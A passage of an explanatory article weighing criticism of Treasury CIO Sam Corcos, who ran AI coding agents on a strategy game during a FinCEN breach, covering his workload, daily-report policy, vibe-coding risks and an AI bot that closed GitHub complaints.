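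Two of these outlets are partisan. Conservatives opposed to Trump founded The Bulwark, and Raw Story is a left-leaning site hostile to his administration. The others mainly cover technology and games, though Gizmodo and Futurism mocked Corcos as freely as Raw Story did.

Some of the claims became stronger in the retelling. Koebler reported that Egypt's new unit went into the game after FinCEN's notice. Raw Story's *Trump official caught vibe coding 'Civilization' game clone* (2026) turned this into an instruction that Corcos gave Claude after the breach, although nobody has established when he gave it. Rampell wrote on Tuesday night that his Claude software was adding music, but on the programme she said that Corcos himself "was literally like choosing theme music" for the factions. The published descriptions of that update don't show him choosing any.

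### Did he neglect the breach?

Rampell originally charged that Corcos had worked on the game "instead of" the breach. GamesRadar+ thought an intrusion at a bureau that fights financial crime sounded like an "all hands on deck" situation for a CIO. Demetri Kofinas, a financial analyst and podcast host, wrote that Corcos should be fired and never hired again. Raw Story added that the Treasury's CIO has authority to respond to security incidents, which makes it harder to argue that the breach was someone else's responsibility.

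The best reply to the charge of neglect is that it remains unproven, because the critics had evidence about the game but none about his work on the breach. Rampell partly conceded this on the programme when she said she did not think he had been up all night, since he was outsourcing the coding.

People often defend an official with a hobby by saying that he can walk and chew gum at the same time. Rampell replied that this presumes "that you care about walking". That shifts the argument from how Corcos spent his time to whether he cared about his job, and there is little evidence about either. In his reply to Tabarrok, Corcos explained what the agents were doing but did not mention the breach. However, officials have good reasons to say little about an intrusion while investigators are still working on it, and FinCEN had its own spokesperson.

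Rampell also made a more modest complaint, which does not depend on how many hours Corcos worked, that he "should at least maintain the appearance of being focused" on the breach. Bank employees were entering reports one at a time because the bulk channel was down, and anyone could see new features appearing in the Treasury CIO's game. By 12:17 a.m. on Wednesday he knew people were asking about it. Pausing the agents would probably have taken him a minute or two, but the updates continued for at least another 26 hours.

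Pausing the game, however, would not have restored any FinCEN system. If the agents really needed almost none of his time, stopping them would have been only for show. That is a fair point about security, but a senior official also has to keep the confidence of the people who depend on his department, and here he could have done so with very little effort. The public record supports this charge best, but it is also one of the least serious, because it concerns his judgement about appearances and not whether he left FinCEN unprotected.

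### Too many jobs

On the programme, Rampell said that Corcos "has like 10 other jobs within this administration". That was an exaggeration, as Edwards (2026), in *Treasury's Sam Corcos Takes On 3 GSA Roles*, listed three acting posts in addition to his Treasury job. But Rampell's point still holds, because the Treasury was sharing its CIO with another agency during a breach.

His defenders could answer that two of the GSA posts overlap and that other officials had held similar combinations. A CIO with a capable security officer under him may manage well enough for months at a time. Nobody has reported that the Treasury needed him that week and could not reach him.

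The complaint about his jobs weakens the complaint about the game. If Corcos had too little time for FinCEN, his three senior posts at another agency, the GSA, are a more likely cause than a game built mostly by AI agents. He also held those posts for months, whereas the public record of the game covers a few days.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent removed Corcos from AI policy work after Corcos held unauthorised meetings with OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Raw Story, which cited a September report by Politico. A Treasury spokesperson said at the time that Corcos still gave policy guidance in his area of expertise. The removal came more than two months before the breach, so it was not a consequence of the dispute over Legatum.

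### Who paid for the AI?

Rampell wrote that if she had subpoena power, she would want to find out who was paying for the "Claude credits", and whether taxpayers were, through the Treasury. She offered no evidence that they were, and Raw Story printed her question without an answer from Corcos.

Gizmodo's subheading was less careful, reading "Your taxpayer tokens at work." Tokens are the small pieces of text that AI companies use to measure, and often bill for, the use of their models. The article does not support the accusation that taxpayers paid for Corcos's AI use, since Dellinger conceded in it that the agents might be Corcos's own.

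The question is reasonable, given the ethics rules on government property, and should be easy to settle. The Treasury's inspector general could check the department's bills without a subpoena, and Corcos could publish his own.

### The daily reports

Two weeks before the breach notice, Corcos had publicly defended asking government employees to account for their work. Robles (2026), in *GSA brings back daily work reports, with threat of disciplinary action*, described a new requirement for the staff of Technology Transformation Services, the GSA unit that Corcos was running as acting director. By 6 p.m. each day, employees had to report:

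- what they had accomplished
- what they were working on next
- any obstacles they faced

Raw Story's *DOGE holdover threatens ‘adverse action’ against federal workers in email order* (2026) presented this as the return of one of DOGE's most criticised policies.

Robles's article appeared shortly after 6 p.m. on 9 November. About two hours later, going by the ID number of his post, Corcos wrote on X: "I believe it is reasonable to ask employees what they are working on." He added that private companies call this a daily standup. In a standup, the members of a software team briefly tell one another what they have done, what they will do next and what is holding them up. The GSA asked nearly the same three questions. The main differences are that it wanted the answers in writing and threatened discipline.

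Outlets disagree about Corcos's part in the policy. Raw Story wrote that he had ordered it, while Novaknown wrote only that he had backed it. Landymore made it sound much broader, as DOGE "once again demanding" letters from federal workers, but the requirement Robles described applied to one unit. Corcos was that unit's acting director, so he was responsible for the rule whether or not it was his idea.

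Dellinger joked that there would be plenty to discuss at the next Treasury standup, implying that Corcos expected his staff to explain their days but had not explained his own.

In Corcos's defense, the rule required employees to report to their managers, not to the public, and he may have been telling Bessent every day what he was doing about FinCEN. The rule also didn't cover what employees did in the evenings. A GSA programmer who built a game after dinner would not have had to report it, so Corcos could keep quiet about Legatum without breaking his own rule.

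But Corcos chose to answer in public, and his answer covered what the computers were working on without saying what he was doing himself. A few lines like those his GSA staff had to write every day, such as "two briefings on FinCEN, one call with CISA", would have answered the charge of neglect much better than an account of how his agents were organised. He might have been unable to publish even that much during an investigation, but he could have said so.

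### Vibe coding and critical systems

Jonathan Last objected to how Corcos thinks about software. According to Raw Story, Last said he would normally support anyone building a *Civilization* clone, but he worried about the same approach being used in more important places. He argued that the more critical a system is, and the worse the result of a failure, the less anyone can tolerate that approach. He called the attitude that "everyone just vibe code, it'll be fine" terrifying, and Rampell agreed. The quoted words are Last's description of the attitude, and no source attributes them to Corcos.

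The principle is sound. Suppose, for illustration, that each change to a program has a 1% chance of introducing a serious fault that the tests miss. After 60 changes, the chance of at least one such fault is about 45%. In Legatum, the result might be a city wall that loses too many points. A player would complain, an agent would fix it within the hour, and at worst someone would have lost a game.

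If a fault in the software that receives banks' reports garbled one report in a thousand, it would damage about 72 of the roughly 72,000 reports FinCEN receives each day. People might not notice for months, until an investigator searched for an account number and couldn't find it. That error rate may be acceptable in a hobby project, but it would be unacceptable at FinCEN. Engineers who work on such systems therefore have people review changes, test them on copies of the real data and release them slowly, even when an AI wrote the code.

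But Legatum is not a Treasury system, and no published evidence suggests that anyone vibe coded FinCEN's software or that AI-written code let the intruder in. To support the charge, critics would have to show that Corcos lowered the standards for the department's own software.

Last's concern isn't entirely hypothetical, however, because the Treasury planned to buy AI coding tools for all its software teams. Koebler called Corcos a leading AI evangelist within the administration. Whether the concern is justified depends on how the department supervises those tools, including who reads the code before release and whether review is stricter for a system that holds bank reports than for a low-risk internal one. Neither the planned purchase nor the way Corcos runs his hobby shows how the department does this.

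Last also said that Corcos was "not an actual tech guy" because his degree was in economics. This is the weakest part of Last's case. Plenty of capable programmers didn't study computer science, and reporters covering the Treasury had earlier counted Corcos among DOGE's engineers there. His record at the department is better evidence of his competence than his degree.

### Complaints on the game's own page

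By 10 a.m. on Wednesday, Borja had reported that GitHub users had started posting issues on Legatum's repository telling Corcos to deal with the breach. One read, "Treasury CIO is too busy vibecoding instead of doing his job." Others were written as bug reports, including one that proposed deleting the game as the solution.

The numbering gives a rough idea of the volume. The proposal for Egypt's new unit, from early Wednesday, was number 142, and a complaint from Thursday afternoon was number 261. At the project's usual pace, merged changes would account for about 80 of the 118 numbers in between. That leaves at least three dozen for complaints, real bug reports and unmerged proposals.

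Novaknown reported that the project responded by adding an AI moderator to close posts that were not about the game. The moderator closed post number 261, "Cyber security breach and E-Filing shutdown", 14 seconds after it appeared.

No published account explains how Corcos's moderator was set up, but such programs usually work like this:

1. Someone opens an issue, and GitHub automatically starts the moderating program and gives it the title and text.
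2. The program sends both to a language model, along with the owner's instructions. These might be to keep bug reports and ideas about the game, and to close everything else politely.
3. The model decides which group the post belongs to and drafts a reply.
4. The program publishes the reply and closes the issue, using either the owner's account or a separate one for the bot.

All of this can easily happen in 14 seconds. The owner decides once, when he writes the instructions, and doesn't have to see any of the posts they affect.

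A language model does this better than a list of forbidden words. If a player reported that soldiers cannot get through a breach in a city wall, a filter that blocked "breach" would close the report, while a model should classify it as a bug. A request for a new disaster in which hackers rob the treasury while the emperor plays games would be harder to classify, because it is both a taunt and a usable idea for Legatum. The model would have to predict what the owner would want.

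A closed issue drops off the default list of open issues, but people can still find and read it, and journalists quoted several that the project had closed. Corcos was also within his rights to keep a bug-report page on topic. Anyone with real information about the intrusion would have done better to take it to FinCEN or the FBI than to the comments on a strategy game.

### Whose replies were they?

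Outlets differ on whether Corcos answered these people himself. Landymore wrote that he was "individually replying to and hiding" the posts, and then that he had automated the task. Rampell told Last that Corcos had closed the reports as off-topic, and didn't mention a moderator. Novaknown wrote that the moderator closed the post about the breach, but also referred to "Corcos's replies" on the page, which carried the "Generated by Claude Code" footer.

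These accounts can all be partly right. The footer identifies the program that wrote the text, but not who decided to send it. Corcos could have read an early complaint and told Claude Code to close it, then set up the moderator when more arrived. Or he could have given one general instruction and never looked at the page again.

On Wednesday afternoon, Dellinger noted that a complaint was still up and took this as a sign that the game did not have Corcos's full attention, since he would probably have deleted it otherwise. But an AI was answering the posts, so the undeleted complaint is no better a guide to how Corcos spent his day than the replies, from which Landymore inferred the opposite.

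Corcos is still responsible for what appeared under his name, just as a director who read only the template is responsible for every letter sent with their printed signature. He has to answer for a system that dismissed posts about a Treasury breach as off-topic, but the replies are not evidence that he saw any particular complaint or of what he thought about it.

Attentive readers could see from the footer that an AI had written the reply. But it appeared under the name of the official in charge of the Treasury's computers, and many people will have read it as his own brush-off. Using an account clearly labelled as a bot, or instructing the AI not to reply to posts about the breach, would have avoided this. It was foreseeable that someone would take a screenshot of the Treasury's CIO calling the breach off-topic.

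### The official response

Corcos's reply on X is the only statement about the controversy that the coverage attributes to him and that shows no sign of AI authorship. The Treasury had not responded to 404 Media's request for comment when Raw Story covered the controversy on the morning of 25 November. FinCEN's spokesperson told Greig which agencies were investigating the breach, but did not defend Corcos in that statement.

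As of early December 2026, no published report describes a letter from Congress about Legatum, an inspector general's inquiry into it or any change in Corcos's four posts. This is weak evidence that officials had decided to let the matter drop, because the story broke the day before Thanksgiving, when much of Washington stops work, and inspectors general do not usually announce an inquiry when they open one.
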